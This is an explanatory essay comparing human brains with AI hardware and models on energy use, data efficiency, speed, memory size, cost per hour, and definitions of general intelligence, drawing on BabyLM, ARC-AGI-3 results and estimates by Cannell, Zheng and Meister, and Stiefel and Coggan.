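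Analog hardware can do the same arithmetic more simply. The current through a component equals the voltage across it multiplied by its conductance, and currents that meet in a wire add up. If conductances store the parameters, a few components can multiply and add without the thousands of switching events a digital circuit needs. The components don't have to be identical, because the network can learn to work with the flaws of its own hardware.

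The drawback is that the parameters then work properly only on that hardware. Hinton called this mortal computation, because what the system has learned is lost when the hardware fails. Brains have the same problem. Even if someone could read the strength of every synapse in a physicist's brain, the numbers would be of little use to a brain with different neurons and connections. The physicist instead has to teach the student to give similar answers.

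Teaching a person is slow because speech carries only around ten bits a second, according to research cited by Olin-Ammentorp. At that rate, it would take 1.5 million years to recite even the low estimate of what a brain's synapses store. A digital model with 100 billion 8-bit parameters can be copied exactly over a ten-gigabit network link in 80 seconds. Copies can also learn from different data at the same time and then combine the changes to their parameters. Hinton concluded that digital computation is the better choice where energy is cheap, because the copies can share so much.

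The figure of 1.5 million years makes the problem look larger than it is, since a student doesn't need the physicist's childhood memories or sense of balance. A textbook can pass on the useful results of a whole career, and printers can copy it exactly. Still, each reader has to learn the contents individually, and each new person has to be raised first.

Because a trained model can be copied, digital computing can save energy overall even if it uses more while running. Training Grok 4 took as much energy as raising 17,700 people, counting only the energy their bodies use. If copies of it did the work of 100,000 people, training would take about 3.1 MWh for each person's worth of work, compared with 17.5 MWh to raise one person. Whether the copies would still have used less energy in total after years of work depends on how much they use to run.

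Digital computing may not always need so much more energy, either. Olin-Ammentorp notes that AI models can now work with 4-bit parameters, which are about as precise as real synapses are estimated to be. Much of the energy chips use to generate text goes to fetching parameters from memory, which has little to do with keeping 0s and 1s distinct. A digital chip that stored its parameters next to its arithmetic circuits could avoid most of that energy use, and its owner could still copy its trained parameters.

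## Do people or machines learn more from less experience?

Models take so much energy to train partly because they learn from so much text. Data efficiency is how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of experience, such as words, pictures or moves in a game, regardless of the energy used.

A learner can often use more energy to make up for having less data, or the reverse. Reading the same text several times takes more energy but no new data. This seemed to help in the 2024 round of BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on a small supply of words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that entries with more computing tended to score higher that year. A company with plenty of text and expensive electricity might instead train a model on more text, fewer times.

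Data efficiency depends less on the substrate than energy use does. If one chip uses ten times as much power as another to run the same program, the program still learns the same amount from each sentence. So if people learn more from each word than models do, the reason may well be how brains learn rather than what they are made of, and engineers could in principle copy that way of learning in silicon.

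### Words heard and words read

Children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many and still do worse than people on many tests (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*). *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites studies in which children handle grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. An adult who reads for two hours a day at 250 words a minute adds about 11 million words a year, or 550 million in 50 years.

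The gap has grown since researchers first made these comparisons. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. At two tokens per word, that is 18 trillion words, or 360,000 times as many as a five-year-old has heard and over 30,000 times as many as the adult reads in 50 years.

These ratios exaggerate the difference in data efficiency, because the learners end up with different skills. Qwen3 learned over a hundred languages and dialects, programming, and a good deal of science, which no five-year-old can do. A fairer comparison is to train a model on about as many words as a child hears and see what it learns.

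### Models with a child's supply of words

The BabyLM competition limits how much text language models can train on. Entrants choose their own text, up to 100 million words in the larger English track and 10 million in the smaller one. Since 2025, the rules have also limited repetition, so a model can read at most a billion words in the larger track and 100 million in the smaller one, counting every rereading. The rules don't limit computing, but Choshen and colleagues think entries are unlikely to use more of it than a child's brain does.

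One of the main tests, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50 percent. Bazin and colleagues use about 90 percent as the score for an individual person. The combined judgments of 20 people score 96 percent.

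The best model in their review is GPT-BERT, which won in 2024. It learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. It scored 81 percent after training on 10 million words, and training on 100 million raised that to only 86 percent.

Progress since then has been slow. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports results on a wider set of language tasks. The winner in the larger track scored 58.4, while a version of GPT-BERT that the organisers had trained under the new limits scored 63.0. The winner in the smaller track scored almost the same as the larger track's winner, 58.3, with a tenth of the words. That was one point above the organisers' best model in that track.

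The organisers changed the mix of tests in 2026, so the overall scores can't be compared directly with those from earlier years. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the top entry in the smaller track as of 8 September, which came from Qiushi Engine, an autonomous AI research system at Zhejiang University. The entry averaged 42.25 across nine measures. The ten leading models the paper compares scored 67 to 73 percent on BLiMP but only 36 to 41 percent on a test of physical common sense, where guessing would give 37.5 percent.

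When *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) appeared, the best posted English BLiMP score for a model trained on 100 million words was 80.75 percent. In *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), a model that learned how to divide words into pieces scored 78.2 percent, compared with 74.7 percent for a standard model in the same track. So the design of the learner matters, but these scores are all below the 86 percent that GPT-BERT reached before the limit on repetition was introduced.

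Models do much worse on grammar that rarely comes up. To turn "the man who is tall is happy" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A learner that moved the first "is" would ask "is the man who tall is happy?" Bazin and colleagues review models that learned from transcripts of conversations with children and failed to follow the main-clause rule. Other models did barely better than guessing on questions of this kind, and did no better after 50 million words than after 10 million.

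Data probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though. Charpentier and colleagues found that some BabyLM models did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which was trained on vastly more text. If that much more text doesn't bring a model to 96 percent, the last few points may be partly due to the test, which compares people's judgments with a model's probabilities. But on tasks that require understanding a passage, Llama and people both did clearly better than the BabyLM models.

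### Sight, touch and teaching

A child also takes in far more than words. The AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second. That comes to about 10^15 bytes of visual data. Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens come to about 10^14 bytes, at three bytes each. By this count, the child has received about ten times as much data as the model, and touch and hearing would add more.

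But LeCun has also used 2 megabytes a second, which would make the two totals about equal. Raw bytes are a poor measure of experience because many are redundant. A wall, for example, looks much the same from one second to the next. Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that a lifetime of sensory input compresses to about as much as the brain's synapses can store. Wilkie Olin-Ammentorp estimates that capacity at 59 to 590 terabytes, so a lifetime's compressed input would be less than LeCun's larger figure for the first four years alone.

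Children born blind are a harder problem for LeCun's argument, because they miss almost all of this visual input and still learn to talk and reason. Touch, movement and hearing presumably teach them much of what sighted children learn by seeing, at far lower data rates. So vision may help a child learn, but the number of bytes can't explain why a child needs so few words.

Training on pictures hasn't closed the gap for models either. BabyLM used to have separate tracks for models that learned from captioned images and models that learned from a teacher's feedback. Choshen and colleagues report that no entry in the image track beat the organisers' own models, and that none in the teaching track beat the best text-only entries. This is weak evidence against the value of seeing and doing, because a few million captioned photographs are very different from four years of handling objects. A child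 also chooses what to look at next and can test a guess by acting on it.

Parents often point at what they are talking about, which should make each word more informative, but teaching may matter less to learning language than it seems. Bazin and colleagues cite a study of the Tsimane, forager-farmers in Bolivia, whose children learn to talk although adults rarely speak to them directly.

### Does the genome count as data?

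Children also start with a brain that evolution has prepared for learning. The genome's 750 megabytes can specify the types of neuron, roughly which regions connect, how synapses change with experience and what a baby pays attention to, though they can't set the strength of every synapse.

The genome could be a substantial head start. The hundred million English words a child hears would take up about 600 megabytes as plain text, slightly less than the genome. Most of the genome has nothing to do with language. Human and chimpanzee genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, which is about 9 megabytes, or as much as 1.5 million words of text. Yet chimpanzees that grow up in human homes, hearing much the same speech as a child, don't learn grammar, so small genetic differences evidently have large effects on what a brain can learn.

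The linguist Noam Chomsky has argued since the 1960s that children couldn't work out grammar from what they hear unless they were born with constraints specific to language. Some researchers think that large language models have refuted this, because the models learn grammar without such constraints. Bazin and colleagues disagree, because models trained on only as many words as a child hears fail at the very constructions that Chomsky's argument is about. They add that this doesn't prove Chomsky right, since a better general-purpose learner might succeed.

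Whether to count the genome as data, like whether to count the energy used by evolution, depends on what we want to know. It counts if we are asking about everything that goes into producing a speaker, but not if we are asking how many words a newborn needs to hear.

The same choice arises for machines. Engineers arrived at today's network designs by testing many others, often on far more text than BabyLM allows, and BabyLM's rules don't count any of that. The rules also let a larger model write some of the training text, and count only the words it writes. A third of GPT-BERT's training text came from Cosmopedia, a collection of text written by a larger language model. Ten million words from such a model can pass on some of what it learned from trillions. So if we add the genome to a child's total, we should add the larger model's training text to the smaller model's total.

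### Learning a new game

Adults and trained models rarely learn anything from scratch. A trained language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. Developing that ability takes a lot of data. Charpentier and colleagues cite research in which the circuits behind it formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and they found that BabyLM models couldn't reliably learn from examples in a prompt. A model may therefore learn very inefficiently at first and efficiently later, because its training has taught it how to learn.

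ARC-AGI-3 measures the later kind of learning. It consists of 135 short games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test of 458 members of the public, who saw each game only once. Every game was solved by at least two people, which is what ARC Prize means when it says that humans can solve all of them. On the 25 public games, however, players succeeded in only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent.

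AI systems caught up suddenly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 99.95 percent for GPT-6 in September. By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7 percent. A player that takes more actions than a typical person gets less credit for a level, so these scores depend on efficiency as well as success.

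ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the most detailed results. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer on average. This is a demanding comparison because the median includes only people who completed the level. If experience means interaction with the game, Astra learned from about half as much as those people did.

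Some of the improvement came from the software around the model. In the foundation's standard setup, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write, and its best score was 62.7 percent. It reached 99.9 percent with a setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar handicap in the standard setup, which discarded its reasoning after each action. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the difference between Astra's scores as a reason to doubt OpenAI's claims. But people remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the setup that preserves reasoning seems fairer for comparing models with people.

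The scoring also favours machines because ARC Prize doesn't count reasoning or tool calls as actions. A model can therefore reason for any length of time before each move, and Astra reduced the experience it needed partly by using computation this way. The human players attempted about nine games in 90 minutes, so they had about ten minutes for each and good reason to try things out instead of planning every step.

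The computation for Astra's best run cost $18,817. If the run covered 55 games, half of those that aren't public, it cost about $340 per game. People were paid about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. If they succeeded as often as they did on the public games, they were paid about $35 per completed game, a tenth of Astra's cost per game. Nearly all of that $35 pays for people's time. ARC Prize calculates that the energy the brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game at the price of electricity.

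The action counts also exclude what each player already knew. Most adults have played many games, and a model may have practised on the public games or on thousands like them. ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of life.

### Choosing experiments

Research is a less tidy test, because each observation can take hours of computing and the researcher has to decide which ones are worth making. A researcher who picks informative experiments needs fewer of them. Needing fewer experiments is close to data efficiency, with computing time as the measure of experience. It isn't energy efficiency, because it leaves out the energy the researcher uses to think, whether in a brain or on a chip.

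In August 2026, models were still worse than experienced researchers at a related skill, judging which research proposals are more promising. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77 percent of the time. Anthropic has since released more models, including Claude Fable 5.2, so the result may be out of date.

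### Learning on the job

Someone who learns a game on Monday can usually still play it on Friday without retraining. *More than MACs* points out that people have no separate phases for training and use. They form short-term memories within seconds, consolidate them over hours of sleep and improve at physical skills over days or months, all in the course of ordinary life. This takes little extra energy, because the brain uses most of its power whether or not it is learning.

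Language models' parameters usually stay fixed after training. Astra learned each ARC game through its notes and preserved reasoning, without changing its parameters. An agent can save such notes and use them again weeks later, which is a form of learning. For facts, rules and plans, this may work better than human memory. But rereading the notes takes energy each time, and the coding agent that Vartziotis and colleagues studied reread about 260 tokens for each one it wrote. Some skills, such as riding a bicycle, are also hard to put into notes.

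Another option is to keep adjusting the parameters as new experience comes in, but training on something new can damage what a model already knows. Yang and colleagues saw this in their small BabyLM models in 2026. After further training, a model could recover its performance on familiar examples and still fail to apply the same skill to new ones, so a test that used only familiar examples would have missed the loss.

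They got better results by training the model on selected new predictions while keeping its predictions on ordinary text nearly unchanged. Both models they trained this way beat ordinary continued training, and the better one raised the overall score from 42.02 to 42.25. The gain is small, and it came from a planned round of training on a fixed set of text. People do something harder whenever they start a new job. They learn things in no particular order and rarely forget how to do the old job.

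## How does the brain compare on speed, size and price?

Comparisons of energy and data leave out the time, space and money a job takes. Neurons are much slower than electronic components. They fire at most about 1,000 times a second, while a chip's clock ticks a billion times or more, and even the fastest axons carry signals about a million times more slowly than wires do.

People are not a million times slower than machines, though. According to *Artificial Stupidity*, the brain takes up to 100 milliseconds to process a complex image. Choosing a response takes longer, and by Hick's law, the time increases by about the same amount whenever the number of equally likely options doubles.

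A language model's speed depends mostly on how fast the chip can read the model's parameters. A Rubin accelerator can read 19.2 trillion 8-bit parameters a second, so if a model has 100 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token, one accelerator can write at most 192 tokens a second for a single user. That is about 96 words a second, or 29 times as fast as a person speaks. But if the model writes 5,000 hidden tokens before it answers, the user waits at least 26 seconds for the first word.

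### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. They count how many different outcomes a person could choose between in a given time. A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. How hard the typist presses each key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

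People seem to take in information slowly even when finger speed doesn't limit them. In blindfold cubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. Tommy Cherry studied a cube for 5.5 seconds before a record solve, taking in about 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second.

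Zheng and Meister list activities that range from about 5 to 50 bits a second, so 10 is a rough figure. They give 13 for listening to English and 39 for speech across 17 languages. These differences are tiny compared with the rate at which the senses receive information. The 6 million cone cells in one eye can each transmit about 270 bits a second, or 1.6 billion in total, which is over 100 million times as much as a typist produces.

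Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. Including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate", though Sauerbrei found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, a reply to the estimate, appeared in 2025. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, cites the reply as an example of how the claim upset people.

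The rate may not be fixed even for one kind of task. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, found that people processed more information per second when tracking became harder. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* puts the capacity of conscious control at 3 to 4 bits a second, lower than Zheng and Meister's figure. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that all these measurements come from behaviour, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings that people don't express in behaviour.

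A bigger problem for comparisons with machines is that bits of behaviour don't measure how much thought went into them. A chess player who takes ten minutes to choose between 32 moves produces 5 bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit a second, yet this may be the hardest thinking that person does all day. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by 10 bits a second gives 2 joules per bit, about 7 × 10^20 times the Landauer limit. The brain looks extremely wasteful by this measure only because the calculation leaves out all the processing behind each choice.

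It is unclear why the brain needs so many neurons to make so few choices. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Markus Meister says there is no useful theory of why the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in making decisions, has about a billion neurons. He suggests that they may let people switch rapidly between tasks. For example, a driver who looks from the mirror to the speedometer needs a completely different 10 bits each time.

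### A large slow memory or a small fast one

Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is slow because slowness saves energy. Moving a bit takes energy, so a machine's power limits how many bits it can move each second. If *M* is the number of bits in memory, *f* is how often the machine uses each one per second, and *e* is the energy needed to move one bit, the power is

*P* = *M* × *f* × *e*.

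With *P* and *e* fixed, a machine that uses its memory 1,000 times as often can have only a thousandth as much of it.

On a low estimate, the brain's synapses store 59 terabytes, and if its neurons average 0.7 spikes a second, the brain uses about 41 terabytes of synaptic strengths every second. NVIDIA's H100, an accelerator from 2022, has 80 gigabytes of main memory and can read 3.3 terabytes a second, according to *More than MACs*. It can therefore read its whole memory about 40 times a second. Thirteen H100s could read as much per second as the brain uses, but they would hold only about one terabyte.

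The trade isn't exactly one for one, because reading from a small memory near the arithmetic circuits takes less energy per bit. But Cannell seems right that an animal that has to remember decades of experience on 20 watts does better with a large slow memory than with a small fast one. He also calls the large slow memory "fundamentally more powerful", but the small fast memory is much better for long calculations that use few numbers.

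The argument also assumes that power is scarce. Cannell calculates that a machine with the brain's design would use about 10 watts at the speed of neurons, 10 kilowatts if it ran a thousand times faster, and 10 megawatts if it ran a million times faster. If the 10-megawatt machine were the size of a brain and lost heat only by radiation, it would be much hotter than the sun's surface, but a machine in a data centre can take up more space and use liquid cooling.

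Cannell concludes that even a superintelligence on conventional hardware couldn't think much faster than an artificial brain on equivalent hardware "at the same clock rate". Because this comparison holds clock rate fixed, an artificial brain whose parts ran a million times faster than neurons could still think far faster than a person.

Even at the same clock rate, the conclusion holds better for some kinds of thinking than for others. Cannell is probably right that quick recognition has little speed left to gain. A neuron can fire at most 100 times in the 100 milliseconds it takes to process an image, so the brain must finish in a chain of about 100 steps or fewer. That chain is hard to shorten much, because combining 1,000 inputs two at a time already takes ten steps.

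Slow, deliberate thought, by contrast, can take far more steps than the task requires. Someone who needs two minutes to multiply two large numbers in their head has had time for 120,000 such steps, while a circuit built for multiplication could finish in a few dozen. Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. A machine that examined a thousand lines of play at once could choose its move much sooner, even if its clock were no faster.

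Existing machines can also run faster with more hardware. If ten Rubin accelerators each hold a tenth of the 100-billion-parameter model, each has only a tenth as much to read per token, so the limit rises from 192 tokens a second to 1,920. In practice, the gain is smaller because the accelerators also have to exchange results. The same hardware can instead serve more people at once by processing their requests in larger batches, which uses less energy per answer but makes each person wait longer.

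### How much space a brain's memory takes

The 59 terabytes come from multiplying 10^14 synapses by 4.7 bits each and converting to bytes. With 10^15 synapses, the total is 590 terabytes. The 4.7 bits correspond to about 26 distinguishable strengths per synapse, an estimate based on measurements in the hippocampus. The total is an upper limit on what synapses store because the calculation treats each synapse's strength as independent of the others.

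If a brain holds 59 to 590 terabytes, it does so in about 1.3 litres. The largest memory among the 170 accelerators that Olin-Ammentorp took from the Lincoln AI Computing Survey is 288 gigabytes. It would take about 205 accelerators with that much memory to hold 59 terabytes, and about 2,050 to hold 590. At 72 per rack, as in NVIDIA's large systems, they would fill about 3 to 28 racks. If each rack takes up 1.5 cubic metres, even three racks have about 3,500 times the volume of a brain. The 205 accelerators would use about 510 kilowatts at 2.5 kilowatts each, the figure implied by NVIDIA's 100-megawatt Rubin site.

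Heat is one reason chips take up so much space. Accelerators produce so much heat that designers keep them flat and attach large cooling systems, while blood can carry heat away from throughout the brain. Cannell estimates that the brain's radius is probably about ten times what its synapses and wiring need. But a brain with a tenth of the radius would have a hundredth of the surface area, and he calculates that at the same power it would reach about 1,180 kelvin without active cooling.

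A machine may need far less than 59 terabytes to match what a person knows. Someone who took in 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would take in about 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister add 0.8 gigabytes for the genome and conclude that a brain never needs to represent more than about 5 gigabytes, a ten-thousandth of what its synapses could store.

Zheng and Meister argue that unconscious learning wouldn't change their total much. They cite an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. If this narrowed the range of angles the kittens saw from 180 degrees to 40, their brains had to learn only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. The argument works for stripes because the same adjustment applies everywhere the kitten looks. It is less convincing for playing the violin, because much of what the player learns is the fine muscle control that the 10-bit figure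 excludes.

So 5 gigabytes is probably too low and 59 terabytes may be far too high. The difference matters for the size of the machine, because 5 gigabytes would fit easily on one accelerator. But information may take up much more room in a form that a machine can use quickly than in its most compressed form, so the lower figure doesn't tell us how small the machine could be.

### What an hour of thinking costs

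Suppose a machine can do a person's job at the same speed but needs 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. It would draw 200 kilowatts, and at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $20 an hour. The brain's power would cost 0.2 cents an hour at the same price. But the office tasks that Zeinali and colleagues used to test AI agents imply a typical wage of about $40 an hour, so the machine's electricity would cost half as much as the person's time.

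But the owner also has to buy the machine. At 2.5 kilowatts each, 200 kilowatts can run 80 accelerators. Suppose each costs $60,000, including its share of the servers and network, and lasts four years. Suppose also that the building and cooling equipment cost $12 million per megawatt and last 20 years. With the machine running all the time, and ignoring interest and staff, an hour costs:

| Item | Dollars per hour | Share of total (percent) |
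|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 20 | 12 |
| Accelerators, servers and network | 137 | 80 |
| Building and cooling equipment | 14 | 8 |
| Total | 171 | 100 |

These prices are assumptions, but they show why critics of Cannell's essay think energy per thought may not determine which substrate people use. If the machine used a tenth as much electricity and nothing else changed, the owner would save $18 an hour. Halving the price of the hardware would save about $68 an hour. If the machine sat idle half the time, the hardware would cost twice as much per useful hour, while the electricity bill would fall.

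At $171 an hour, the machine costs over four times as much as the person, so in this example hardware is what stops it from competing. It becomes much cheaper per job if it can work faster or do several jobs at once. The next table compares three ways of doing a seven-hour task, assuming equally good results and the same total power in both machine cases:

| | Energy (kilowatt-hours) | Time (hours) | Cost (dollars) | Space (litres) |
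|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, counting only the brain's energy and volume | 0.14 | 7 | 280 | 1.3 |
| Machine doing one job at ten times human speed | 140 | 0.7 | 120 | 1,700 |
| Machine doing 20 jobs at once at human speed | 70 | 7 | 60 | 83 per job |

A person is the best choice for a buyer who cares only about energy or space. The fast machine is the best choice for a buyer who needs the answer within the hour, although it uses 1,000 times as much energy as the brain. Running 20 jobs at once is cheapest, provided there are 20 jobs to do. At ordinary prices, electricity then makes up only $7 of the $60 cost per job, but at $3 per kilowatt-hour it would cost $210 per job.

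The ranking changes again when a machine has to carry its own power. A robot with a one-kilowatt-hour battery could run a 20-watt brain for 50 hours, but the 200-kilowatt machine for only 18 seconds. A radio link to a data centre would avoid the problem, as long as the robot stayed in range and could wait for the reply.

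## Does the answer change when intelligence need not be human-like?

Comparisons based on office work and conversation favour the brain because people do these things well. General intelligence also covers tasks that people do badly, and the brain uses a great deal of energy on some of them.

Suppose a person takes a minute to multiply two five-digit numbers. The brain uses 1,200 joules in that time. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) gives a figure of 0.04 billionths of a joule for one operation on a graphics chip of the time. Even if the chip needed 100 operations for an exact answer, the person would use 300 billion times as much energy. In practice, someone has to type the numbers in. Ten seconds of typing on a 30-watt laptop uses 300 joules, plus 200 for the brain, which reduces the chip's advantage to a factor of about 2.4.

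Sandberg's example is sorting or adding up a list of a thousand items, which takes a computer microseconds and a person about an hour. In that hour the brain uses 72,000 joules, while a 250-watt chip uses 0.0025 joules in ten microseconds.

People are slow at arithmetic because they do it through a general-purpose system whose individual steps take seconds, not because neurons are unsuited to it. Sandberg has no doubt that someone could wire biological neurons together to add or sort quickly. A synaptic operation takes at most about 0.29 picojoules, so a neural circuit built for multiplication could perform 10,000 synaptic operations on about 3 billionths of a joule. The 1,200 joules a person uses are therefore evidence about the brain's design, but very little evidence about neural tissue as a material.

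People have the advantage in handling unfamiliar objects. Someone might clear 20 of them off a table in a minute, using 60 joules of brain energy for each, or 300 joules if the whole body is counted at its resting rate. A robot with a 145-watt chip would use 60 joules in about 0.4 seconds, so it would have to work seven times as fast as the person to match the brain, even if it never dropped anything and its motors used no energy. If it matched the person's speed but failed one time in five, its chip would use about 540 joules per success. At that speed and failure rate, a chip would have to draw less than 16 watts to use less energy per success than the brain.

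Most jobs mix the two kinds of task, so whether the brain or the robot is more efficient depends on the proportions. With these figures, the robot uses 1,200 joules less than the brain for each multiplication and 480 joules more for each object. It therefore uses less energy overall on any job with more than two multiplications for every five objects.

### What counts as general intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition avoids choosing the tasks by hand. It includes every environment that a computer program could describe, and gives an agent the score

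Υ = Σ 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*(*μ*),

where *V*(*μ*) is the reward the agent can expect in environment *μ*, and *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. One that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

This measure gives human specialities very little weight, because a world with kitchens, jokes and other people presumably takes an enormous number of bits to describe. A machine that did well in many simple environments could therefore outscore a person even if it couldn't make tea. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. The weights also depend on the choice of programming language.

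The formula doesn't include energy, so a gigawatt machine that scores slightly higher than a person counts as more intelligent. Dividing the score by the energy used doesn't help much, because a device that always gives the same answer will earn some reward in some environments while using almost no energy. It could easily beat the brain on reward per joule. To compare efficiency sensibly, we first have to set a minimum level of ability. The obvious choice is "as good as a person", which makes human tasks part of the comparison again.

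François Chollet defines intelligence as a kind of efficiency. Roughly, it is the skill a learner gains, weighted toward situations unlike those the learner has met, divided by the learner's prior knowledge plus experience. Chollet also prefers to test on tasks suited to people, since no learner is good at everything.

The brain should do better on this definition, but its score depends on how much knowledge we count as built in. Suppose one learner has 900 units of relevant knowledge built in and needs 100 units of experience to acquire a skill, while another has 100 built in and needs 500. The first needs only a fifth as much experience, but the second is more efficient if we also count built-in knowledge, because its total is 600 units rather than 1,000. A person's score therefore falls if we treat what evolution provides as knowledge of the task. People's advantage in needing less experience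 has also shrunk, now that GPT-6 Astra needs fewer actions than the median person on most levels of ARC-AGI-3. Chollet's ratio also leaves out energy, so the brain could score highest on it and still be a poor choice of substrate where electricity costs matter.

### Proofs that people had not found

AI has now produced results in research mathematics, which once looked like distinctively human work. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve a certain logic problem, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an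 internal Claude model had found the core of a separate refutation with no human input.

The same month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. In Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction.

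People do mathematics, so these results still count as human-like intelligence in the ordinary sense. They show that a machine can surpass people at some of the hardest work people do. But we can't use them to compare the energy that people and machines need per proof, because people had worked on these problems for years without solving any of them.

A cost figure is available for a related result from July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a proposed digital signature system. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours, with usage costs of about $100,000. If 12 percent of that paid for electricity, as in the earlier example of a 200-kilowatt machine, and a kilowatt-hour cost ten cents, the model used 120 megawatt-hours. That is as much energy as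 68 human bodies use in two years, which is how long HAWK had survived expert review. This is only a guess, because a usage price doesn't show how much electricity the work took. The model may well have used more energy than the reviewers, but it found an attack they had missed.

### Where the 2.7 gigawatts come from

Several well-known estimates of the energy a thinking machine would need start from what it takes to imitate a brain. Stiefel and Coggan, for example, got 2.7 gigawatts by multiplying the 270 kilowatts of the Blue Brain simulation by 10 for a whole mouse brain, then by 1,000 for a human one. The figure already appears in an earlier draft of their paper, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*.

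The result depends partly on the computer they started with. By their figures, it performed about 5.4 billion operations per joule, while the Frontier supercomputer performs 80 billion. If the simulation ran equally well on Frontier's hardware, it would need about 180 megawatts instead of 2.7 gigawatts.

But either machine would run far too slowly. Keeping up with a living brain would take about 30,000 times as much power. Stiefel and Coggan include this slowdown in a formula for the power that a superintelligence would need:

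*E* = *E*<sub>brain</sub> × *f* × *G* × *s*.

Here *E*<sub>brain</sub> is 12 watts, and *f* is how many times more efficient the brain is than a computer, which they put at 2.7 × 10^13. *G* is the number of people the machine has to outthink together, in this case all 8 billion. They set *s*, the margin of superiority, at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's. The machine would need 7.8 × 10^24 watts, or about 2 percent of the sun's output. Outthinking just one person would take 9.7 × 10^14 watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. They conclude that superintelligence is highly unlikely on current kinds of chips, though not impossible in principle.

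Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 225 million, but the calculation uses 900 million, which makes both totals four times too high. The total in the earlier draft was 100 times lower because it counted 8 million brains instead of 8 billion but used a slowdown ten times as large. If the rest of the argument were right, superintelligence would still be infeasible after correcting the division, since it would need 200 times America's generating capacity instead of 800 times.

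The main weakness is *f*, which compares the energy a brain uses with the energy a computer uses to simulate one in detail. If a machine needed that much energy to think, 43 seconds of thought would take about 3 × 10^15 joules. Google's median Gemini prompt uses 864 joules, and the response is roughly what a person can say in 43 seconds.

Stiefel and Coggan don't count writing text, or success in other limited domains, as equaling human intelligence. They think a machine must match the highest human abilities, including the ability to act and adapt. They accept that it needn't copy the brain's structure, and that a less detailed imitation might save a factor of a thousand. But they insist that it must do the same amount of computation, just as pulling a cart takes the same work whether a car or an ox does it.

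The work needed to pull a cart is the same whatever pulls it, because it depends on the cart and the road. Comparing thinking to pulling a cart assumes, without proof, that each mental task also requires a fixed amount of computation, whatever performs it. Multiplication is a counterexample, since a chip gets the right answer with a tiny fraction of the activity that goes on in a brain doing the same multiplication. Other tasks may have no such shortcut, but that has to be shown for each of them.

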